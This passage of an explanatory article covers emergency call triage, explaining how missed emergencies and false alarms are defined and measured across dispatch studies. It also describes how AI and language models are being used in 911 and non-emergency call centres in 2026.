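# Setting limits on missed emergencies and false alarms when AI triages emergency calls

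## How emergency calls are sorted and where language models are used

Emergency call triage is the sorting of calls to an ambulance, fire or police service by how quickly the caller needs help. Services sort calls because they have fewer vehicles than callers, and because callers often cannot tell a pulled muscle from a heart attack. A service can miss an emergency by giving it a low priority (under-triage), or raise a false alarm by rushing an ambulance to someone who does not need one (over-triage). A more cautious service usually misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms, so someone has to decide how many of each are acceptable, either openly or by default.

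For decades that choice has mostly been built into the written procedures that dispatchers follow. Since about 2022 some call centres have used AI for parts of the work, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. US call centres receive more than 240 million 911 calls a year, according to the telecommunications agency NTIA. Medical calls have been studied the longest, partly because a hospital diagnosis can later show whether the call was an emergency.

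### One call, from pick-up to ambulance

Suppose a man calls because his wife has chest pain. The call-taker first asks for the address and phone number, so that help can still find them if the line drops. The call-taker then asks a few questions that every medical caller gets: what happened, how old she is, whether she is awake and whether she is breathing. If she is not breathing, an ambulance leaves at once and the call-taker coaches the husband through chest compressions. If she is breathing, the call-taker moves on to questions specific to chest pain: whether she is fully alert, whether she can speak between breaths, and whether she is clammy or changing colour.

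The answers determine a priority code. In the most widely known system, the code might be 10-D-1, where 10 stands for chest pain, D for the second-highest level of urgency, and 1 for the reason for that urgency, which is that the patient is not fully alert. The service's medical leadership has decided in advance which vehicle and crew each code gets. A dispatcher, who in larger centres is a different person from the call-taker, then picks the nearest suitable ambulance.

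What the code buys varies a great deal:

- With a lights-and-siren response, the crew leaves immediately and may pass red lights. A fire engine may go too if it is closer.
- With a delayed response, the ambulance drives at normal speed or the call waits in a queue, where more urgent calls overtake it.
- With a transfer to a nurse, no vehicle leaves. A nurse or paramedic at a desk asks longer and more open questions, and ends with self-care advice, a referral or an upgrade to an ambulance.

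England's 2017 ambulance standards set an average response time of 7 minutes for the most life-threatening calls and 18 minutes for the next category, which includes suspected strokes. For the two lower categories, the target is to reach nine in ten patients within two hours and three hours, respectively.

The consequences of missing an emergency depend on what response the caller gets instead. If the call-taker transfers a heart attack patient to a nurse, the nurse may catch the mistake within minutes. If the patient is put in a two-hour queue, the mistake can be caught only if somebody rings back or the service checks on waiting callers. Anyone counting missed emergencies therefore has to define first which of these responses count as urgent.

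### Four ways of deciding the priority

A dispatch protocol is a scripted or criteria-based procedure that turns a caller's answers into a response priority. The **Medical Priority Dispatch System**, which the physician Jeff Clawson began in Salt Lake City in the late 1970s, is scripted. Call-takers read the questions as written, and the answers determine which of six priority levels the call gets, from Omega (may not need an ambulance) to Echo (emergencies such as cardiac arrest). Call-takers need training in the script but no clinical qualification.

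In **criteria-based dispatch**, the dispatcher, often a nurse or paramedic, has a list of signs that justify each priority and largely decides how to word and order the questions. The system began in 1990 in King County, which includes Seattle, and Norway and Denmark use versions of it.

**NHS Pathways** is software used by the 111 advice line and several ambulance services in England. Call handlers without a clinical background ask questions that check for the most dangerous explanations first, then milder ones. The answers determine the type of care and the time limit, such as an ambulance now or a family doctor within a few days.

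In **physician-led dispatch**, of which France is the usual example, an assistant takes the details and passes most medical calls to a doctor. The doctor talks to the caller and decides whether to give advice, arrange a home visit, or send an ordinary ambulance or a mobile intensive-care team.

A service that uses a script can shift the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms overnight by changing which vehicle it sends for a given code. Under physician-led dispatch, much of that balance depends on the habits of individual doctors, so it is harder to see and slower to change.

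### Counting the two errors

In an invented example, an ambulance service receives 1,000 calls. Later evidence, called the reference standard, shows that 100 of them were emergencies. This evidence could be the ambulance crew's assessment or the hospital diagnosis, for example.

| | Was an emergency | Was not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent response | 90 | 270 (false alarms) | 360 |
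| Lower response | 10 (missed emergencies) | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual rates come from dividing one cell by a row or column total.

| Rate | What it measures | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of emergencies that the service caught | 90/100 = 90% |
| Miss rate | share of emergencies that it did not catch (one minus sensitivity) | 10/100 = 10% |
| Specificity | share of non-emergencies that got a lower response | 630/900 = 70% |
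| False-alarm rate | share of non-emergencies that got an urgent response (one minus specificity) | 270/900 = 30% |
| False omission rate | share of low-priority calls that were emergencies | 10/640 = 1.6% |
| False discovery rate | share of urgent responses that went to non-emergencies | 270/360 = 75% |

The miss rate and the false omission rate both describe the same ten patients, and people easily confuse them. The miss rate is these patients' share of all emergencies, while the false omission rate is their share of all calls given a low priority. The difference matters most where emergencies are rare. If the same sorting method, still with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, were used on a phone line where only 10 calls in 1,000 are emergencies, it would catch nine and miss one, among 694 low-priority calls. The false omission rate would drop from 1.6% to 0.14%, or about one call in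 700, even though the method would still miss one emergency in ten.

A system that estimates the probability of an emergency also needs a decision threshold, the probability above which it chooses the urgent response. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate at that threshold together make up its operating point. Suppose the ambulance service in the table lowers its threshold and now catches 95 of the 100 emergencies, while false alarms rise from 270 to 450. That is 36 more false alarms for each extra emergency caught. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse the service judges a missed emergency to be than a false alarm. An error limit specifies the maximum for one of the error rates, how that rate is defined, and the confidence required. For example, a service might require a miss rate below 5%, shown with 95% confidence.

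The bottom row of the table is the hardest to fill in because a patient who got advice over the phone and stayed at home may have no later record, while a patient who got an ambulance has the crew's record.

### What AI does in call centres in late 2026

The newest figures on AI use come from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, reported on December 3 by Carey (2026) in *Survey*. It found that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that have only begun to look at products, so the share using AI daily must be lower. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff.

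**Answering non-emergency lines.** Most US centres also answer an ordinary phone number for noise complaints, minor reports and questions about paperwork, and several announced AI agents for these calls in the second half of 2026. Smith (2026), in *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*, reported a launch by the Colorado Springs police in September. In October, Ankeney (2026), in *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, described Boulder's plans for an agent named Ashley.

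Salt Lake County's call centre takes about 850,000 calls a year, of which about 600,000 are non-emergency, and officials say about 70% of those are routine questions, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. That is about 420,000 routine calls a year, almost half of the total, which makes an AI agent attractive. The centre scheduled its agent to start on December 4, 2026.

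A missed emergency here is a caller who rang the ordinary number with something urgent and got an answer or a report form instead of a dispatcher. For example, someone might ask for a routine check on an elderly father who has sounded confused since the morning, which could be a stroke. A false alarm does much less harm, since it takes a minute or two of a dispatcher's time and sends no vehicle. So it makes sense to transfer callers on slight suspicion, and the Salt Lake centre's director, Ivan Whitaker, told KSL that the agent is "set very sensitive" for that purpose. The phrase refers to a decision threshold but doesn't give its value.

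The published figures mostly measure workload. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, handles up to 40% of calls on the administrative lines. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) credits AI with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at the same centre and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California. These figures cannot show whether the assistant is safe, because an emergency that it wrongly fails to pass to staff also counts as a reduction in their workload. In Hanna's *Santa Maria police will use AI for non-emergency calls* (2026), the Californian city's police chief acknowledged that the technology could make errors and added that other cities had introduced it successfully. Judging that success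 requires counting missed emergencies as well as diverted calls.

**Screening duplicate crash reports.** New Orleans is the best-known case of AI answering 911 itself, but AI does not answer all of the city's 911 calls, and much of the coverage got this wrong. In August 2026 the Shreveport Times ran a headline saying that AI would answer the calls in place of humans. Outlets including the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions before the paper corrected its story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

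The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs 911 in New Orleans, describes its AI tool in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The tool answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. A caller who answers "yes" is told that the centre knows about the crash and that anyone involved or with more information should stay on the line, while others may hang up. The centre records these calls like any other. It has used the tool since the autumn of 2023, and only for these calls.

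New Orleans 911 uses AI to handle some calls because of congestion. The district's director, Karl Fasold, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car accident brings in 20 or more calls. NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* notes that during a surge all calls wait in the same queue, whatever their urgency. A call about a cardiac arrest can therefore wait behind repeated reports of the same crash.

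An emergency could be missed if a caller says "yes" and hangs up while knowing something the centre does not, such as that a passenger is trapped, or if a caller has seen a second crash nearby and thinks the question is about that one. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), a corrected newspaper story, raises the worry that such agents may fail to understand strong accents. The rule reduces that risk because callers go to a person if the software cannot make out a "yes", but the software could still make the dangerous mistake of hearing "yes" when the caller said something else. A reader quoted in TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) worried about callers who pretend to order a pizza because it is not safe to speak freely. The rule also covers them, since they have not said "yes", though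 they go back to waiting, as they would have without the tool. OPCD describes the tool as "heavily audited" but gives no error rate in its explainer.

**Prompting dispatchers during live calls.** A human still takes the call, but software may transcribe or translate the conversation, or raise an alert when it detects certain words. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, supervisors receive keyword alerts about critical incidents so that they can monitor the calls live, according to CISA. APCO International, the dispatchers' association, is putting its own protocols into a commercial assistant called CommsCoach ASSIST, according to the association's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026).

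Language models could also propose the priority. *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers* (Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler, 2026) tested how well GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could grade how critical each case was from call transcripts. The models used the ABCDE scheme, which emergency clinicians use to check airway, breathing, circulation, neurological state and the exposed body, in that order. Both did well without detailed guidelines, and well-designed guidelines improved the results significantly. A finished transcript is an easier test than a live call, in which the caller may be shouting and many questions are still unanswered.

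When software advises a dispatcher, an emergency is missed only if the software gives no alert or suggests too low a priority and the dispatcher goes along with it. Translation errors are harder to catch, because a dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language cannot tell on their own that "tight chest" was translated as "sore chest".

**Checking finished calls.** Supervisors have traditionally replayed a small sample of calls to check whether staff followed the protocol. CISA lists software that reviews calls for accuracy, critical information and adherence to procedure, which makes it practical to check far more of them. Here, a missed emergency is a call that was given too low a priority and that the software then passes as correct. This mistake does not delay that patient's ambulance, since the call is over, but it keeps the case out of the centre's error count and leaves the cause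 uncorrected for later callers. The risk is greatest when the software scores only whether the call-taker followed the script, because a call-taker can ask every question as written, enter every answer correctly and still put a patient with a heart attack in the two-hour queue.

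## How accurate dispatchers and protocols have been

*Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) examined 27,886 ambulance missions from 2011, all sent by the dispatch centre for Vaud, Switzerland. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with at least five years' field experience. They used criteria-based dispatch to choose between lights and sirens and two slower responses. At the end of each mission, the ambulance crew graded the patient from 0 to 7 on the NACA score, a severity scale common in western Europe. The study counted grades 4 to 7 as emergencies. Grade 4 means that the patient's vital signs could deteriorate, and grade 7 means that the illness or injury is lethal.

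| | Emergency (grades 4–7) | Not an emergency (grades 0–3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and sirens | 3,416 | 12,333 (false alarms) | 15,749 |
| Slower response | 561 (missed emergencies) | 11,576 | 12,137 |
| Total | 3,977 | 23,909 | 27,886 |

Dami and colleagues reported an under-triage rate of 4.6% in Vaud. They divided the 561 missed emergencies by the 12,137 missions with a slower response, so their figure is a false omission rate. Dividing 561 by the 3,977 emergencies gives a miss rate of 14.1%. Dispatch researchers often borrow a 5% limit on under-triage from trauma care. Vaud's false omission rate is within that limit, but its miss rate is nearly three times the limit.

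"Over-triage" is just as ambiguous. The published rate for Vaud, 78%, is the share of lights-and-siren missions that went to non-emergencies (the false discovery rate). The share of non-emergencies that got lights and sirens (the false-alarm rate) is 52%.

Both ways of counting missed emergencies are legitimate. The false omission rate matters to a patient who has just heard that the ambulance may take two hours. The miss rate matters to someone who is about to have a stroke and wants to know whether the service will notice. A simple formula connects them:

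miss rate = false omission rate × (low-priority calls ÷ emergencies)

Vaud had about three low-priority missions for every emergency, so its miss rate is about three times its false omission rate. A service can have a low false omission rate and still miss many emergencies. Suppose 4% of a service's calls are emergencies and it sets priorities by tossing a coin. It would miss half of the emergencies, but only 4% of its low-priority calls would be emergencies, so it would meet the 5% limit.

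Where researchers draw the line between emergency and non-emergency matters about as much. Of Vaud's 561 missed emergencies, 446 were grade 4, the lowest grade counted as an emergency. Dispatchers missed 18% of grade 4 patients but only 2% of grade 7 patients. If only grades 5 to 7 had counted as emergencies, the miss rate would have been 7.7% and the false omission rate 0.9%. So the same dispatch decisions in Vaud could give an under-triage rate of anything from 0.9% to 14.1%.

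### The same gap in other services

*The triage performance of emergency medical dispatch prioritisation* (2025) covers 242,576 ambulance responses in South Africa's Western Cape province in 2018 and 2019. Call-takers gave each call one of two priorities, and crews later colour-coded the patient, with red and orange counting as emergencies. The study reports under-triage of 15.3% (the false omission rate), which is the share of lower-priority calls where crews coded the patient red or orange. It also reports "modified" under-triage of 46.3% (the miss rate), which is the share of red and orange patients whose calls were given the lower priority.

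The two rates can suggest different problems. For unresponsive patients in the Western Cape, the false omission rate was 26.6% but the miss rate was only 1.4%. Call-takers sent nearly all of these patients an urgent ambulance, and the few they didn't were often in real danger. For pain unrelated to the heart, which made up a fifth of all calls, the false omission rate was 14.8% but the miss rate was 92.7%, because call-takers gave almost every such call the lower priority. A manager who went by the false omission rate would retrain staff on unresponsive patients, even though they already missed very few of those emergencies.

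The next table applies both definitions to the published counts from these two services and three others. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) covers all ambulance missions around Tampere, Finland, in August 2021. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) covers the Quebec City region. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues, 2025) covers injured patients in the Oslo area.

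| Service | Emergencies | Low-priority calls | Missed emergencies | False omission rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaud | 3,977 | 12,137 | 561 | 4.6% | 14.1% |
| Western Cape | 54,481 | 164,990 | 25,219 | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Tampere | 814 | 4,075 | 126 | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Quebec City | 19,487 | 20,210 | 1,082 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Oslo (injuries only) | 1,028 | 331 | 156 | 47.1% | 15.2% |

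Dispatchers in Tampere and Oslo have practically the same miss rate, although their published under-triage rates are 3% and 15%. The Tampere figure, which Nilsbakken and colleagues cite in their introduction, is a false omission rate, while the Oslo figure is a miss rate. Oslo's false omission rate is 47%, but it is high because the Norwegian trauma registry mostly contains people who were badly hurt or whom a hospital trauma team met on arrival. The count therefore leaves out thousands of minor injuries that correctly got a low priority.

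In their Quebec study, Nicoletta and colleagues define under-triage as the miss rate in their methods, but the 5.4% in their results is the false omission rate. The error makes little difference there because the region had almost as many emergencies as low-priority calls, so the two rates are nearly equal. In Vaud, the same error would have changed the result by a factor of three.

### How strong the evidence is

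Bohm and Kurland (2018), in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, reviewed research published between 2012 and 2017 and found 18 studies that measured dispatch accuracy. Using GRADE, a standard method for rating how far a body of evidence can be trusted, they rated 13 studies very low, four low and one moderate. Almost all the studies analysed existing records, and their definitions differed too much for Bohm and Kurland to pool the results. A very low grade means that the true error rate could be far from the published one, not that dispatchers perform badly.

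In the studies of overall priority, sensitivity ranged from 78% among experienced nurses in Rovigo, Italy, to 96% in a Swedish county. Specificity was highest in Rovigo, at 84%, and lowest in the Swedish county, at 15%. Part of this apparent trade-off comes from the studies' different definitions of an emergency. The Swedish researchers counted patients whom crews coded red, orange or yellow, while the Italian researchers counted patients who needed a doctor.

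This otherwise careful review mislabels a figure from a study of 211,473 ambulance dispatches in Perth, Australia. It gives a negative predictive value of 0.47%, which would mean that nearly every low-priority patient was in a critical condition. The study's other figures show that 0.47% must be the false omission rate. The miss rate was 6.7%, about fourteen times as high, because critical patients were rare.

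Later reviewers have not rated the evidence any higher. Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) reviewed telephone triage more broadly for the Irish government in *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances*. They screened 10,687 studies, included 14, and rated the evidence on every outcome as very low certainty.

The Quebec data support a firmer conclusion because two sets of rules can be compared on the same calls. The province uses the Medical Priority Dispatch System's codes, but a committee of experts decides how urgent each code is. Over the three years, the local rules had 94.5% sensitivity and 25.0% specificity, while the system's standard priorities would have had 90.0% and 32.6%. Nicoletta and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher priority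 than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Ties count half, so guessing scores 0.5. The local rules scored 0.699 and the standard ones 0.703, so the committee had made the service more cautious but no better at telling emergencies from non-emergencies. In June 2023 it made the rules more cautious still, raising the urgency of 102 codes and lowering that of 24. Sensitivity rose from 94.4% in 2022 to 95.5% in 2023, and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%.

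### Recognising a cardiac arrest

Cardiac arrest has been studied more than most conditions because survival depends on minutes and it is usually clear afterwards whether an arrest happened. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 16 studies with 6,955 patients. Dispatchers recognised a median of 73.9% of the arrests, with a range from 14.1% to 96.9%. Some of that spread arises because the studies defined recognition differently. Six accepted only a particular dispatch code, others accepted certain words on the recording, and one counted sending two ambulances. Many studies also excluded hard cases, such as calls from someone who was not with the patient.

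Measured sensitivity can depend on what counts as recognising a cardiac arrest. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* (Watkins, Jones and colleagues, 2021) followed patients whom one English ambulance service took to one hospital over a year. Of 184 patients who were in cardiac arrest before the crew arrived, call handlers had coded 134 as cardiac arrests, a sensitivity of 72.8%. The researchers listened to the recordings and found that in 12 of the 50 missed cases, the call handler had started giving resuscitation instructions later in the call, after choosing the wrong code. Counting those cases as recognised raises sensitivity to 79%.

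The study's specificity was 99.4%, compared with 48% in Vaud, but its call handlers only had to pick out cardiac arrests, which most other emergencies don't resemble. Watkins and colleagues left out types of call in which an arrest was implausible, because including them would have raised specificity to almost 100%. Even at 99.4%, 74 of the 208 calls coded as cardiac arrests were something else.

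The 72.8% may also be too high, because the study left out patients whom the crew found dead and did not take to hospital. This group probably includes people who died because nobody recognised the arrest in time.

Much of the difficulty comes from what callers can see and describe. In around 40% of cardiac arrests, the patient keeps gasping after the heart stops, and a frightened relative may report this as breathing. The odds that the call handler would recognise the arrest were about 70% lower when the caller described the patient as breathing, and 60% lower when the patient was female.

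A dispatcher who fails to recognise a cardiac arrest may still send an ambulance quickly. In Vaud, 98% of the patients with lethal conditions got lights and sirens, whatever the dispatcher thought was wrong. But when the arrest isn't recognised, the people already in the room don't get coached in chest compressions. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* (Ellensen, Wisborg and colleagues, 2016) cites a Dutch study in which 14% of patients were alive after three months when the dispatcher had recognised the arrest, and 5% when the dispatcher had not. Ambulances also arrived later for the unrecognised arrests.

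### Recognising a stroke

Dispatchers find strokes harder to recognize. Sensitivity ranged from 53% to 86% in Bohm and Kurland's review, and Viereck and colleagues cite other studies that found 31% to 66%. The 86% came from the Medical Priority Dispatch System's stroke questions in Salt Lake City, which had a specificity of only 27%. Vaud's own stroke scale had a sensitivity of 68% for strokes that had begun within the previous five hours, and a specificity of 99%. The Salt Lake City and Vaud studies tested different groups of callers, so these figures do not show which set of questions is better.

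A stroke often doesn't sound like one over the phone. In the Salt Lake City study, more than one in ten stroke patients were recorded as a "sick person", and another one in ten as having fallen. *The difficult medical emergency call* cites a study in which dispatchers had coded 47% of the unrecognised strokes as an unclear problem. Only 35% of those patients were sent an ambulance at the highest priority. An unrecognised stroke therefore often gets a slower response, unlike most unrecognised cardiac arrests.

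The same thing happens with emergencies in general. Vaud's dispatchers used the label "undefined problem" for 60% of all missions, but for 84% of the emergencies they missed. An AI system that does well on textbook descriptions of strokes and heart attacks may therefore do much worse on the calls where most misses occur.

### Dispatchers with and without a nurse

Sweden's emergency number offers some evidence on whether more medical training reduces errors, because its dispatchers have 14 weeks of training and can ask a registered nurse to advise them or take over the call. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) compared 22,345 calls that dispatchers prioritised alone with 1,158 in which a nurse was involved.

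| | Dispatcher alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the most urgent patients | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Miss rate | 45.4% | 70.4% |
| False omission rate | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 32.7% | 15.2% |

Calls with a nurse had a much higher miss rate than calls that dispatchers prioritised alone, but a somewhat lower false omission rate. The two measures can disagree because emergencies made up only 33% of the calls with a nurse, compared with 45% of those without one. The study itself defines under-triage differently, as the share of all calls, at any level of urgency, that got a lower priority than the crew thought right. That share was 22.9% without a nurse and 32.0% with one.

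None of this shows whether the nurses helped. Dispatchers decided when to ask a nurse, and they probably asked about the calls that puzzled them, which anyone would find harder to sort. The nurses' calls also had less than half the false-alarm rate, so the nurses may simply have been more willing to accept a slower response. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign nurses to calls at random, as a later trial in Copenhagen did with AI alerts for cardiac arrest.

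### Deciding afterwards what was an emergency

All of these rates depend on a later judgement about which patients were emergencies. Most studies take that judgement from the ambulance crew, who see almost every patient who gets an ambulance. But the crew's judgement depends on which part of the mission it covers. Vaud's score reflects the patient's worst condition during the mission, so someone who collapsed on the way to hospital counts as a missed emergency even if nothing was detectable during the call. In the Western Cape, researchers used the last entry in the crew's record, so a patient with severe asthma who recovered after treatment could count as a false alarm. Swedish crews graded patients before giving further care, so their grades come closest to what the dispatcher had to judge.

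Even a grade given on arrival can misstate how urgent the case was at the time of the call. A seizure may stop before the crew gets there, and a slow bleed may get worse. The problem is greater for low-priority patients because they wait longer. If a patient with a real emergency recovers during the wait, the case isn't counted as missed. A reasonable decision to give a minor complaint low priority is also wrongly counted as a miss if the patient gets worse before the crew arrives.

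Crews also know what priority the dispatcher chose, which may influence their own assessment. In the Swedish data, crews entered only "Same assessment as the dispatcher" in 3,237 reports. The researchers left these reports out, which probably makes the dispatchers look less accurate than they were. Including them could have overstated the dispatchers' accuracy, since some crews may have ticked the box without thinking.

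Some misses are not mistakes. In 36 of the 561 misses in Vaud, a doctor at the scene had not asked for an urgent ambulance, mostly because the patient was receiving palliative care. Excluding these cases lowers the miss rate only from 14.1% to 13.3%.

Some researchers define an emergency by the ambulance crew's decisions about transport rather than by a severity grade. In Quebec, a patient counted as an emergency if the crew judged that the trip to hospital had to start immediately or needed lights and sirens. This standard can misclassify patients who are treated successfully before the trip. For example, a barely conscious diabetic patient may recover after receiving sugar, travel to hospital without urgency, and be counted as a false alarm.

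The Finnish study avoids this by also counting certain treatments as proof of an emergency, such as glucose through a drip or adrenaline for an allergic reaction. However, unless the crew recorded their own view of the urgency, the study counted a patient who died as an emergency only if the ambulance had come with lights and sirens. Some of the worst misses could therefore count as correct decisions.

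The organisation behind the Medical Priority Dispatch System objected to the Quebec study on broader grounds. In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) argue that a patient who turns out to be stable may still have needed an urgent response. For example, a crew may find nothing serious in a clammy patient over 35 with chest pain, but nobody could have known that over the phone. The organisation has an interest in defending its product, but it is fair to argue that the dispatcher and the protocol are not to blame for such a false alarm. The call still makes an ambulance unavailable to anyone else.

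They also object that the study merged very different priority levels into one "urgent" group, and the Quebec data partly support this objection. Specificity rises from 25% to 42% without the middle priority level, for which crews may decide whether to use lights and sirens.

**Hospital diagnosis.** Hospitals can find injuries and illnesses that ambulance crews cannot. The Oslo study used a hospital injury score to measure severity. Among badly injured patients given a low priority by dispatchers, more than half were over 66, and about half had had a low-energy fall, such as tripping at home. Badly injured patients who were fully or almost fully alert were also much more likely to get a low priority, and a crew might have underestimated their injuries too.

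But a diagnosis does not show how urgent the case was. Two patients may both be diagnosed with stroke even though one rang within the hour and the other after three days, when a fast ambulance could do little. Hospital records also leave out people who never went to hospital. And by the time a doctor examines the patient, the crew's treatment may have changed the patient's condition, which is why Dami and colleagues used the crew's score instead.

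Deaths soon after a call are hard to misrecord, and national registers can reveal them even if no ambulance went. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* covered 94,488 callers in Denmark who had not been given an ambulance with lights and sirens. Of these, 152 died the same day, or about one in 620. A panel of doctors reviewed the records and call recordings. According to Ellensen and colleagues, the panel judged none of the deaths definitely preventable and 12%, or about 18, potentially preventable.

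Those figures are reassuring, but early death is a narrow definition of an emergency. It leaves out stroke patients who survive but never speak again, and it includes people whom no ambulance could have saved. *Characteristics of low acuity prehospital emergency patients with 48-h mortality* reports a median age of 83 among patients in Copenhagen who died within two days of a non-urgent ambulance trip to hospital.

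A longer follow-up catches more bad outcomes, but a smaller share of them are related to the call. One study in Burns and colleagues' review found under-triage of 8.7% within a day of the call, 10.6% within three days and 13.1% within a week. Some of the patients counted only in the longer follow-ups probably became ill, or much more ill, after the call.

Most of the studies above count only patients a crew saw, so they exclude callers who never got an ambulance. Vaud's figures generally leave out callers whom dispatchers passed to a nurse or an on-call doctor. The Quebec study covers only patients who went to hospital, so it cannot show what happened to people the service persuaded to stay at home.

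Leaving these callers out can distort the two rates in opposite directions. Suppose Vaud had passed another 5,000 callers to nurses and 1% of them, or 50 people, had emergencies. Counting them would add 50 missed emergencies, raising the miss rate from 14.1% to 15.2%, and 4,950 non-emergency low-priority calls, lowering the false omission rate from 4.6% to 3.6%. A service could therefore appear to improve by sending more people to the nurse line while missing more emergencies.

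*Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* linked English ambulance calls about suspected COVID-19 to patients' later records, including those of 2,000 patients who were not sent an ambulance. Within 30 days, 70 of these 2,000 patients had died or needed organ support, such as a ventilator. The decision to send an ambulance had a sensitivity of 95% for these outcomes and a specificity of 17%. Since COVID-19 could worsen over a week or more, staying at home may well have been right for some of the 70 at the time they rang.

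### Using these figures as a baseline for AI

A limit of zero missed emergencies would hold AI to a standard that none of the five services in the earlier table meets. They missed between 6% and 46% of emergencies, as judged by ambulance crews or, in Oslo, by a hospital injury score. Dispatchers typically fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests, and often a larger share of strokes.

These results do not set a number that an AI system has to beat. If a company reported 4% under-triage for its software, that could be slightly better than Vaud's 4.6% or far better than its 14.1%, depending on the definition of under-triage. It could also reflect an easier mix of calls. The tests of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on call transcripts do not allow a fair comparison either, because no dispatcher in Vaud or the Western Cape sorted those transcripts. A fair comparison needs the same calls,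 the same definition of an emergency and the same follow-up for the software and the dispatchers. It also needs the rates of both missed emergencies and false alarms, because software that sends an ambulance to everyone misses no emergencies but sends ambulances to callers who don't need them.

The English cardiac arrest study gives a rough idea of how much AI could gain just by following the protocol more strictly. In 79.8% of the arrests, the caller at some point described the patient as unconscious with absent, noisy or ineffective breathing, which under the protocol should lead to a cardiac arrest code. Software that applied this rule every time would catch about 80% of arrests, compared with the call handlers' 73%, although with so few patients that difference could be due to chance. Specificity would fall from 99.4% to 95.7%, raising the number of false cardiac arrest codes from 74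 to about 600 among the roughly 14,000 other calls in the study. To improve both sensitivity and specificity, AI would have to use something other than those descriptions, such as the sound of the patient's breathing.

It also matters whether an AI system is compared with the protocol or with the people who use it. Ellensen and colleagues listened to 299 Norwegian emergency calls and found that operators used the criteria cards as intended in 64% of them. An AI system that never skips a question might beat these operators without better medical judgement. Patients would still benefit, but a centre might get the same benefit more cheaply from better training or software that reminds staff of the next question.

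These studies provide almost no baseline for the ordinary phone lines that several US centres are now handing to AI agents, because they cover people who rang an emergency number or a medical advice line. If someone rings the police about a noisy neighbour and mentions that the neighbour has collapsed, there is little reason to assume that staff would catch the emergency as often as they catch a cardiac arrest on 911. A centre that wants to know whether its AI agent misses more emergencies than its staff did would have to measure how often staff miss them before the switch, or review recordings from that time.

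## Where numerical limits on missed emergencies come from

A centre that knows how often its staff miss emergencies still has to decide how many misses to accept, and ambulance medicine has never agreed on a number. The best-known attempt to agree on one was the Neely Conference, a meeting of emergency-service experts in January 2003. Schmidt, Cone and Mann explain in *Criteria Currently Used to Evaluate Dispatch Triage Systems* that some services wanted to offer low-priority callers something other than an ambulance, and researchers needed common criteria for testing whether that was safe. According to *Suboptimal prehospital decision-making for referral to alternative levels of care* (Magnusson, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2022), the experts thought clinical criteria could in theory define who needs an ambulance, but they could not agree on which criteria to use or how much under-triage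 to accept.

Nineteen years later, Magnusson and colleagues still found no agreement on how many mistakes are acceptable when ambulance crews examine patients and leave them at home. They say the number should be "as low as possible". That cannot serve as a limit, because a service can always miss fewer emergencies by taking everyone to hospital. They point out that this would crowd emergency departments, which also endangers patients.

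They also think a limit of zero is unrealistic, except perhaps for the most severe kinds of mistake. Hospital doctors miss emergencies even when they see the patient in person. In one meta-analysis that Magnusson and colleagues cite, doctors missed 9% of strokes and similar events at the patient's first visit to an emergency department. To meet a 5% limit for strokes, a dispatcher would have to miss a smaller share than that over the phone.

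### The target borrowed from trauma care

Dispatch researchers borrow the 5% limit on under-triage from trauma care, where it is paired with a limit of about 25–35% on over-triage. The American College of Surgeons, which verifies US trauma centres, wrote both limits for ambulance crews choosing between a trauma centre and an ordinary hospital after examining the patient at the scene. A dispatcher must decide how quickly to send help using only the caller's description.

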